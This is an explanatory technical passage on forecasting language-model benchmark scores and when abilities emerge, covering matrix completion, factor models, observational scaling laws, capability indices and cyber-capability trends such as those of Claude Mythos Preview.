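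Both figures are optimistic. The search selected the benchmarks that worked best on this table and measured the error on the same table. The calculation also counts the five revealed scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median.

The same counting rule affects a harder test on new releases. For each of 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on earlier models, revealed a few randomly chosen scores for the new model, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

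If a model has 40 known scores and five are revealed and counted as perfect predictions, the median of all 40 errors is only about the 43rd percentile of the errors on the 35 hidden scores. With ten revealed, it is the 33rd percentile of the errors on the remaining 30. If the errors are normally distributed, the median error on the hidden scores alone would be roughly 5.8 points with five revealed and 4.0 with ten, instead of the published 4.83 and 2.57. Revealing more scores still helps, but less than the published figures suggest.

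This test also excludes hidden scores for which BenchPress could not produce a prediction. A benchmark on which no earlier model has been tested has no loadings, so the method cannot predict scores on it. Developers often most want predictions for new benchmarks.

### Where filling in fails

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress does badly on a model whose pattern of scores resembles no other model's in the table. When they removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target model's, the errors grew. Typical error varied about fortyfold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. Models with many known scores, strong models and reasoning models were easier to predict.

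Predicting a benchmark's missing scores also requires another benchmark that correlates with it. Of the 132 benchmarks that shared at least five models with another one, 127 had a best match with a correlation of 0.85 or stronger, positive or negative. Some pairs share only five models, though, and among a hundred unrelated benchmarks that each share five models with the target, about seven would pass that threshold by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, the test of professional work, which correlates at 0.99 with a web-search test on just five leading models. They warn against concluding that the two are related.

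An analyst can identify many of the unreliable predictions in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small network to estimate each prediction's error from how much different methods disagreed and how much data supported the prediction. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions that the network rated most reliable and 3.10 points for the top 60%. A developer could use the predictions rated reliable and run the benchmarks for the rest.

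On the August 2026 update of the table, BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points, the lowest of the 329 method settings compared, so the choice made on the May data was still the best one. Adding 45 models and 120 benchmarks reduced the error by only 0.2 points, probably because the table became sparser as it grew.

The method also works on other collections. On Stanford's HELM, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. On a larger public collection of 653 models, its median error was 2.89, compared with 7.00 for guessing. The method's errors were nearly the same on both collections, but its gain over guessing was much smaller on HELM, so an error in points means little without a baseline.

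*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network with about 78 million parameters. It was trained to fill gaps in more than a million artificial tables with many kinds of factor structure and many patterns of missing cells. Given a new table, it fills all the gaps in one pass, without fitting anything to that table.

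Saha and colleagues used four sets of language-model scores to test a method trained on artificial tables, with 15 columns revealed. It explained more variance than kernel ridge regression, a standard method for curved relationships, on a February 2026 version of the BenchPress data and on a merged table. It explained less on MMLU and on a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors. Training on artificial tables is therefore a workable substitute for fitting a factor model, but not clearly a better one.

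### Several factors against one average

BenchPress mixes scores from many sources. Zhu's table of scores is smaller but comes from a single evaluator and has no gaps in the 96 rows used for prediction. The test mentioned earlier, which predicts each benchmark from the other eleven, uses these rows and the fold procedure above. Its main targets are the four work-related benchmarks: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The table gives the best result among four learning methods for each set of predictors, averaged over those four targets.

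| Predictors | Typical error (standard deviations) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size measures | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven | 0.474 | 77% |
| First of three factors alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors, release date, size and other model data | 0.438 | 80% |

A model's average score predicts its unmeasured scores much better than its release date and size do, and three factors predict them slightly better still. The error of 0.474 is close to what eleven benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 would give in the earlier example. Adding release date and size to the factors does not improve the prediction.

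The poor result for the first factor alone does not show that a general factor predicts badly. Zhu calculated the factor scores from rotated loadings in a way that largely removes what each factor shares with the other two. Because the factors overlap heavily, each factor's scores lose most of the general ability, and the regression recovers it only when it includes all three. The average score is a fairer proxy for a general factor, and Zhu uses it for the main comparison.

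In that comparison, using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), from about 0.225 to 0.188. That is a reduction of about a sixth, but on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error falls only from 7.1 points to 6.5. The reduction in mean squared error was 0.056 for τ³-Banking, 0.038 for τ²-Bench, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1 and 0.026 for GDPval. The interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

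Many rows are the same model with a different reasoning setting, so a held-out row could have a near-copy among the training rows. Keeping one row for each of 89 distinct models gave almost the same gain, 0.038. The folds still mix old and new models, so this tests filling in missing scores rather than forecasting.

The choice of learning method affects the result more than the duplicates do. Elastic net, another linear method, gave a gain of 0.036, almost the same as ridge regression. The three factors increased the squared error with both tree-based methods, by 0.23 for random forests (roughly doubling it) and 0.18 for gradient boosting. A decision tree predicts in steps, so it needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum of three numbers, and about 77 training rows don't support many splits. The tree methods also did worse than ridge regression when all of them used only the average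 score, so the increase in their error is weak evidence against the extra factors. But the plan Zhu fixed beforehand did not specify a learning method, so the result is less secure than that of a fully specified test.

### How one factor and a better prediction can both be right

Parallel analysis found one factor in the same 96 rows. The two results are compatible because the tests have different thresholds. A second pattern needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count as a factor, but it can improve a prediction as long as it reduces the error by more than estimating it adds.

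The earlier example of two benchmarks with correlated leftovers (unique variances of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.1) shows how far apart these thresholds are. Parallel analysis would ignore a pattern that small. An analyst who knows the general factor predicts the first benchmark with a squared error of 0.2. Also knowing the score on the second benchmark reduces the error to 0.15 (0.2 − 0.1² ÷ 0.2). That gain of 0.05 is larger than the one Zhu found.

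The predictive test is also more sensitive because it compares two predictions for the same models. When a model's score is unusual, both predictions tend to miss in the same direction, and this shared error cancels when they are compared.

Neither result shows that the work-related benchmarks measure a separate ability. The three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks even more, by 0.048 on average. And when Zhu hid one work-related benchmark, the other three were still used as predictors. Hiding all four at once would show whether academic tests alone can predict performance on work-like tasks.

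### Forecasting models stronger than any in the table

Predicting beyond the range of the data adds little error if the relationship stays the same. With one predictor and 47 models, the standard formula gives an error only about 10% larger for a new model three standard deviations above the average than for a model at the average. But in the earlier coding example, extra training raised a benchmark's intercept from 50% to 58%, so a forecast from older models would be 8 points too low, however many older models the analyst had.

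Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed the best-known method for this task in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the computation used in training. Companies' training methods differ in efficiency, so such a law usually has to be fitted to three to five models from one family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues replaced computation with ability estimated from benchmark scores, which let them combine models from many families.

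One study analysed the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. All eight benchmarks contribute to the first component, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

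They then checked whether the components behave like a measure of scale. They estimated each model's training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. For Llama 2 7B, this is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within a family, the first component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation:

S = θ log C + ν

where S is the component score, C is computation, and θ and ν differ between families. The fit was close, with more than 90% of the variance explained in the families they examined. The lines were looser for the second and third components.

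The remaining step links the components to a harder target benchmark. The predicted accuracy is

Y = hσ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the logistic function, the β weights and α come from regression, and h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. All families share this equation. For example, if a tenfold increase in computation raises S₁ by 0.5 and β₁ is 2, the logit rises by 1, which takes a score of 50% to 73% when h is 1.

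For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 stronger models. They also estimated the components from only these 47 models. The three components usually predicted the stronger models' scores better than computation or parameter count did, including on tasks that other researchers had called emergent. Three components also predicted better than one, although the best number of components varied somewhat between tasks.

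### Forecasting GPT-4's agent scores

Ruan and colleagues also predicted performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps, for example by using a computer or playing a game. They used models tuned to follow instructions and held out the top 10% on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The models used in the fit scored at least 10 points lower, but they found that the predictions matched the held-out scores closely. The fit gave the most weight to HumanEval, the test of writing short programs.

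The result suggests that ordinary tests contained much of the information needed to predict agent performance in 2023 and 2024. But it is based on very few held-out cases, and the most striking involved GPT-4. Benchmark scores for closed models also came mostly from their developers, while those for open models came from standard test software, so the two groups were not tested under the same conditions.

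Ruan and colleagues calculated GPT-4's components from its own scores on the simpler benchmarks and predicted only its agent scores, so they did not forecast GPT-4 before it existed either. To forecast an untrained model, one would first have to predict its components from the line for its family and the planned amount of computation. This step adds the line's error to the forecast, and it requires computation figures that developers of closed models rarely publish.

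### How the preregistered forecasts fared

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models, to guard against tuning their method to data they already had. By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B, from eight families.

They judged the forecasts accurate on the tasks once called emergent, even for Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the forecasts were reasonable for models prompted to work step by step. For models prompted to answer directly, they were somewhat off, although the new models still followed the general trend. The components again predicted scores better than computation did.

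This is stronger evidence than a test on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the equations to suit the new models. However, the new models came out within about four months and before the first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced later that September. The test therefore doesn't show how well the equations would work after a change in training methods.

Ruan and colleagues also applied the method to GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, three tests from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The forecasts were again reasonable and better than those based on computation, though these new fits were not preregistered. Ruan and colleagues left out IFEval and MuSR because existing open models hardly scored above the minimum, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from the other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found that the specific factors for IFEval and MuSR changed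 the most with a chat template, so these two tests may be harder to forecast than the three that were included.

The method has no such advantage in filling in missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted it to the BenchPress table, where its median error was 5.94 points with the eight best-covered benchmarks as inputs, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. When they filled in the whole table first, the error rose to 12.17. They attribute part of the gap to the sparse data, since the method was designed for a nearly complete set of inputs. They also consider it better for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

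Kearns tested whether a factor model that includes model size would better predict the scores of stronger models. He held out the top 20% of scores and predicted them with his structured capabilities model, which had a lower error than the scaling-law approach, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accounting for measurement error and model size in one factor model may be statistically sounder, but it has not been shown to improve forecasts.

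### Forecasting with one number per model

The simplest forecasts assume a single dimension. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gives each AI model one capability level C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

p = σ(a(C − D))

The item response formula discussed earlier for single questions can also be applied to whole benchmarks. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, a model at level 1 should score 27% and a model at level 3 should score 73%. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models connect the benchmarks they took.

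*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 38 benchmarks and 179 models on this kind of scale. It forecasts by extending the trend in capability level over time. An analyst can then use a benchmark's difficulty and slope to convert a future level into an expected score. Because the scale combines old and new benchmarks, the trend can continue after scores on an old one reach their ceiling.

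The main weakness is that two models with the same level get the same predicted score on every benchmark. The method therefore can't represent the pattern Epoch AI named Claudiness, in which models of similar overall strength differ in how well they use computers or solve advanced mathematics problems. The comparisons above give an idea of how much accuracy this loses. In Zhu's table, the error was 0.474 standard deviations with one average and 0.433 with three factors. In the BenchPress data, the median percentage error was 10.1% for the one-factor method and 7.8% for the full method.

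Epoch AI's correlations between its index and individual benchmarks imply similar errors. The median correlation of 0.90 leaves an error of about 0.44 standard deviations, and the lowest, 0.46, leaves 0.89, which is only slightly better than guessing the average. These figures are approximate because they come from rank correlations, and they understate the error because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

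The index is less useful for comparing models released at about the same time. If their index scores are half as spread out as in the full table, the formula for restricted range lowers a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72. The prediction error in points stays the same, but it is now 0.70 of the standard deviation of those models' scores on the predicted test. A single index can forecast the general rise in scores fairly well but help little in predicting which of two new models will do better on a particular test.

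## Forecasting which abilities will appear together

An analyst can also use a fitted factor model to estimate when an ability will arrive. The analyst chooses a score that counts as having the ability, finds the level of the general factor at which models reach that score, and estimates when models will reach that level. Doing this for two abilities gives the expected time between their arrivals.

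### From loadings to dates

For one ability, the model on the logit scale is

logit(p) = a + bg + s

Here p is the success rate and g is the AI model's level on the general factor. The intercept a is the logit we expect when g is 0, and the slope b is the gain in logits for each unit of g. The specific part s is how much better or worse the AI model does on this ability than g predicts. A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, so when s is 0 the crossing point is

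g = −a ÷ b

Suppose ability A has a = −2 and b = 2, and ability B has a = −3 and b = 2. A crosses at g = 1.0 and B at g = 1.5. If the best models gain one unit of g a year, A should arrive six months before B.

The specific parts make this gap uncertain. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Dividing by the slope gives each crossing point a standard deviation of 0.25, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35. B then has an 8% chance of coming first. If the specific parts have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the chance is 24%.

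The next table gives the probability that the two abilities cross within three months of each other.

| Standard deviation of specific parts | Same expected crossing point | Expected crossing points 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 logits | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 logits | 52% | 22% |
| 1 logit | 28% | 22% |

Two abilities that share a general factor will therefore emerge together only if their difficulties are also close and their specific parts are small. When the specific parts are large, even equally difficult abilities will usually arrive more than three months apart.

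Two abilities can correlate highly even if their specific parts aren't small. If g has a standard deviation of 1 across models, specific parts of 1 logit give A and B a correlation of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80, close to the average of 0.79 in Zhu's table. Two abilities that correlate as strongly as a typical pair of Zhu's benchmarks could still arrive in the unexpected order about a quarter of the time if their crossing points were half a standard deviation of g apart.

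The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a scale for such estimates. On this scale, a benchmark's difficulty is the capability level at which the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If two benchmarks differ in difficulty by 7 points, the best models would reach an expected score of 50% on them six months apart at the faster pace and 14 months apart at the slower one. Measurement error limits the precision of these estimates. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is nearly three months of progress at the faster pace.

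### Tasks once called emergent

The idea that some abilities appear without warning became prominent in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues listed more than a hundred abilities found in large models but not in small ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives thresholds for some of them. Arithmetic from a few worked examples appeared at about 2.3 × 10²² training operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Performance on MMLU rose above chance at about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, in a model with 175 billion parameters.

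Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit climbs steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on whole answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Instead of accuracy, they measured the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can improve gradually. Like accuracy, it stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The Brier score, another smooth measure, sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues caution that this need not mean better answers, because two equally uninformative predictions can have different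 scores. On a four-option question, a model that picks an option at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

Scoring rules can therefore create a jump in measured ability, but some abilities do start late even on a smooth measure. A forecaster mainly needs to know whether results from weaker models are enough to predict the point at which an ability will appear.

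Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They used the method described earlier, but for the two arithmetic tasks they fitted the equation only to models trained with at most a quarter of the computation used for Llama 2 7B, because slightly larger models already scored close to perfect. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs, since a test of school mathematics might make the prediction too easy.

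The forecasts accurately located the rise from near-chance to high performance, even when the models used for fitting were only slightly above chance. The margins of error could be wide for Persian questions, because few models were above chance. The method did less well on writing words in the phonetic alphabet, which Ruan and colleagues suggest may depend on skills that their benchmarks barely cover. In factor terms, much of the variation in scores on that task is specific to it.

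Their published equations can also be used to calculate the gaps between tasks. One version of each equation expresses a model's ability as the training computation the Llama 2 family would need to match it. In this version, the logit for three-digit subtraction is 5.50 log₁₀C − 8.92, where C is that computation, apparently in units of 10²¹ operations, as in their list of models. Solving each equation for three success rates gives these crossing points.

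| Task | 20% success | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Unscrambling words | 2.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Questions in Persian | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

At a threshold of 20%, subtraction and multiplication emerge together, but at 80%, multiplication needs almost six times as much computation as subtraction. The gap depends on the threshold because subtraction has a much steeper slope, so models go from poor to good at it over a narrower range of computation. Across all four tasks, the 50% crossing points span a factor of about 100, although all four were on the same list of emergent abilities.

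The prompt can also shift a crossing point. When models answer GSM8K questions directly, the equation puts the 50% point at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a long extrapolation. When they work step by step, it is about 5 × 10²³. GSM8K therefore comes after the Persian questions when models answer directly, but before the unscrambling task when they work step by step.

### The order of learning within training

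Du and colleagues saw scores on four tests rise above chance at the same loss, so the abilities tested did start to improve together. The tests cover two languages, several subjects, and both multiple-choice and open answers. But two of them are Chinese counterparts of the other two, and a score just above chance is far from a useful one.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied a much larger set of tasks. They propose that models learn skills in a stable order, in which combinations follow their components, and call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. To test it, they followed ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital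 or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. For each model, they ranked the tasks by this checkpoint, then correlated the rankings for every pair of models. The 45 correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first in every model, followed by simple string operations, then changes of word form and translation. Long chains and harder reasoning came last.

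The 45 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent comparisons would. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last in its ranking, which raises the correlations if the same tasks were too hard for most models.

The agreement also depends on how Liu and colleagues define learning. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86. When they instead used the point where a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average fell to 0.53, and the lowest correlation was 0.09. They explain that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task.

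A stable learning order helps forecast which abilities will emerge together, but it doesn't show how far apart they emerge. Two models could learn all 91 tasks in the same order even if one learned a particular pair a billion tokens apart and the other learned that pair half a trillion tokens apart. With about 20 checkpoints per model, many tasks also appear to emerge at the same time only because the model wasn't tested in between.

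Knowing a task's components was less help in predicting when it would emerge than the hypothesis suggests. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in three before both. These exceptions make up 29% of the comparisons, so forecasters can't assume that a combined skill will emerge after the skills it seems to require.

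Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the whole learning curve of 26 combined tasks. They described each task by a vector that summarises the model's internal activity just before it answers. They predicted accuracy on a held-out task as a weighted combination of the model's accuracy on other tasks, with the weights depending on how similar the tasks' vectors were. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

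The R² in this study is a squared correlation, which measures the shape of the predicted curve but not its height. For the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, predicting from simple tasks alone gave a slightly higher R² than predicting from all tasks (0.86 compared with 0.84), but the average error grew from 10 points to 24. A curve that is 24 points too low could cross an 80% threshold much too late or never.

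The method also fills in a missing curve using the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same checkpoint, so it does not forecast the future. It needs a model that can already do the task at least some of the time, because Liu and colleagues computed each vector only from prompts the model answered correctly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that when an ability emerges varies randomly between training runs, and it can vary so much that some runs never gain the ability. Some of the paper's smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

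The same study looked for the cause in the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. Two abilities that need the same attention pattern might therefore appear together in a training run even if they have little else in common. A factor estimated from finished models might not reflect this link.

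Some components form on a more regular schedule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A formula based only on batch size (the number of text samples per training update) and context length (the length of each sample) explained 97% of the variance in when these heads formed. Doubling the context length reduced the number of updates needed by about a third. Factor models include neither setting, so two models with the same general ability could still form these heads at different times.

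### Abilities that no model has shown

The method can't date an ability that every existing model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test's correlations and loading are undefined. The analyst then can't estimate the slope b, which is needed to calculate the crossing point.

A zero score sets a lower limit on the distance to the crossing point, but that limit depends on the unknown slope, b. Suppose the strongest model, at g = 0, gets none of 100 questions right. Its true success rate is then probably below 3%, which is a logit of about −3.5. That puts the crossing point at least 3.5 units away if b is 1, 1.7 if b is 2, and 0.9 if b is 4. The scores set no upper limit.

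Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem because a few of their models were already slightly above chance. For a harder ability, evaluators can give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages in a browser, awards up to 16 points for the capabilities a model gains on the way to running its own code. Models that never finish can still get different scores, so the test's loading on g can be estimated. But the analyst must then assume that the final steps relate to g in the same way as the earlier ones. If the last step needs a skill that no model has, the forecast will be too early.

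### Whether cyber skills rise with general ability

Co-emergence matters most for abilities that could cause harm. If skill at attacking computer systems depends mainly on g, any sufficiently strong model will have it, whether or not the developer intended this. If the skill depends largely on factors specific to it, whether a model has it depends more on how the developer trains the model.

In the example of A and B, training that raises B's specific part by 1 logit moves its crossing point from 1.5 to 1.0, so A and B arrive together with no change in g. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* also raises the possibility that benchmark scores correlate because developers work on each domain separately. If so, the gap between two abilities can change whenever developers move their spending. New training methods could also change the gap, though the evidence that reasoning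 models weakened the general factor is thin.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety tests depend on general capability by correlating each one with the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 71% of the variance among chat models, and many safety tests correlated highly with it. The strong link between dangerous knowledge and reasoning in the Allen Institute's BenchMIRT study, described earlier, is the same kind of evidence.

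These correlations show that stronger models tend to have more knowledge of hazards, but not when they acquire it. *FUSE* (2026), a test of chemical and biological risks, suggests that questions about hazards are harder for models than questions about general science. Its knowledge section has 3,773 questions, mostly on general science. Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower on a subset of 138 questions about enabling knowledge than on the full set, and Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific skill overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards. A forecaster who used science scores to predict when models will acquire hazardous knowledge would therefore predict too early a date.

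More evidence is available on cyber skills. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that reasoning models did best on cyber-attack tests, but all models of the time failed above a certain difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress at uneven rates on every task relevant to attacks. Success at analysing source code, for example, did not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker can't see the code. Cyber skills may therefore have several different crossing points rather than one.

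In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

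Anthropic and its critics disagree about the cause. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic's account that nobody trained the model for these skills and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That would mean g rose. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber-attacks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If so, the increase was in the specific part.

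The two accounts predict different results on other tests. A rise in g should also raise scores in mathematics, science and ordinary coding, while a rise in the specific part should leave them near their trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent blog post, argues that Anthropic also made more than eight months of general progress in two months with Mythos Preview. If so, the model was about six months ahead of the usual pace overall, close to Epoch AI's seven months for cyber skills, and the specific part need not have risen much. But the interval of 3 to 13 months fits either account, and the two estimates use different baselines.

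Differences between cyber skills are some evidence that AI capability is partly specific to each skill. Epoch AI found a clear jump in developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known weakness) but no clear jump in finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May 2026, but spending on the search also rose sharply in that period, and the model found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked curl library.

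Scoring affects the size of the jump too. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of weaknesses in Firefox into 181 working exploits, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. If an exploit takes ten steps and each must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 95% multiplies the number of finished exploits by about a hundred. A large jump in finished exploits can therefore come from a much smaller change in the underlying skill.

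Test conditions also shift the apparent crossing point. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced an earlier crossing. AISI reported at first that the model could not complete a simulated network called Cooling Tower, but Epoch AI cites an AISI result in which the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

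It is harder to establish whether cyber skills are rising faster than general ability over the long run. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government estimate that cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with eight months previously, but that estimate has no matching figure for general ability. Epoch AI's domain indices can't provide one, because *Domain-specific ECI* rescales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can show a sudden jump in one domain, but not a slow divergence between domains.

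### A fair test of co-emergence forecasts

A fair test would use pairs of abilities that no model has yet but on which some models show partial progress. For each ability, the forecaster would fix the questions, scoring rule, success threshold, prompt and token budget in advance. The test should include pairs that the factor model predicts will appear together and pairs that it predicts will appear far apart in time. Otherwise, a forecast that all abilities appear at once would look good.

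The forecaster would then publish a predicted gap for each pair, with probabilities. For A and B, with specific parts of 0.5 logits, there is a 76% chance under the model that A comes first by more than three months, a 22% chance that they arrive within three months of each other, and a 2% chance that B comes first by more than three months. A real forecast also needs a probability that one or both don't arrive before the deadline. Otherwise the forecaster could leave the slow pairs out of the scoring.

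The Brier score is a suitable way to evaluate these probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting by language models, defines it as the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by giving the true probabilities. If A comes first by more than three months, the forecast above scores (0.24² + 0.22² + 0.02²) ÷ 3 = 0.04. If the two arrive together, it scores 0.40. A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.22 whatever happens.

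The most important baseline is a separate trend line for each ability. Suppose that the best model succeeded 12% of the time on A and 5% on B six months ago, and now succeeds 27% and 12% of the time. These figures fit the earlier equations at g = 0 and g = 0.5. If each logit continues in a straight line, A will reach 50% in six months and B in twelve. The factor model predicts the same gap, so it adds nothing to the forecast when g rises steadily.

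The factor model could forecast better than separate trend lines when an ability has few scores, because other benchmarks help to estimate each model's g. It could also do better when the pace of progress changes. If g starts to rise twice as fast, both abilities appear sooner and the gap in months between them halves, but separate trend lines would adjust only after new scores on each ability came in. A good test would therefore record the gap in units of g as well as in months, so that a wrong estimate of the pace isn't mistaken for a wrong estimate of the crossing points.

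There would be fewer independent results than pairs. Ten abilities make 45 pairs but have only ten crossing dates, and one unusual model could shift several of those dates. Crossings can also be observed only when a developer releases a model. If the strongest models come out every two months, a true gap of one month will appear as either zero or two months.

No published study appears to have run such a test. The preregistered forecasts by Ruan and colleagues, described earlier, come closest, but they treated each task separately, gave no probabilities for the gaps between tasks, and covered only four months. A new test would also need harder tasks, since today's strongest models would already be far past these crossing points.
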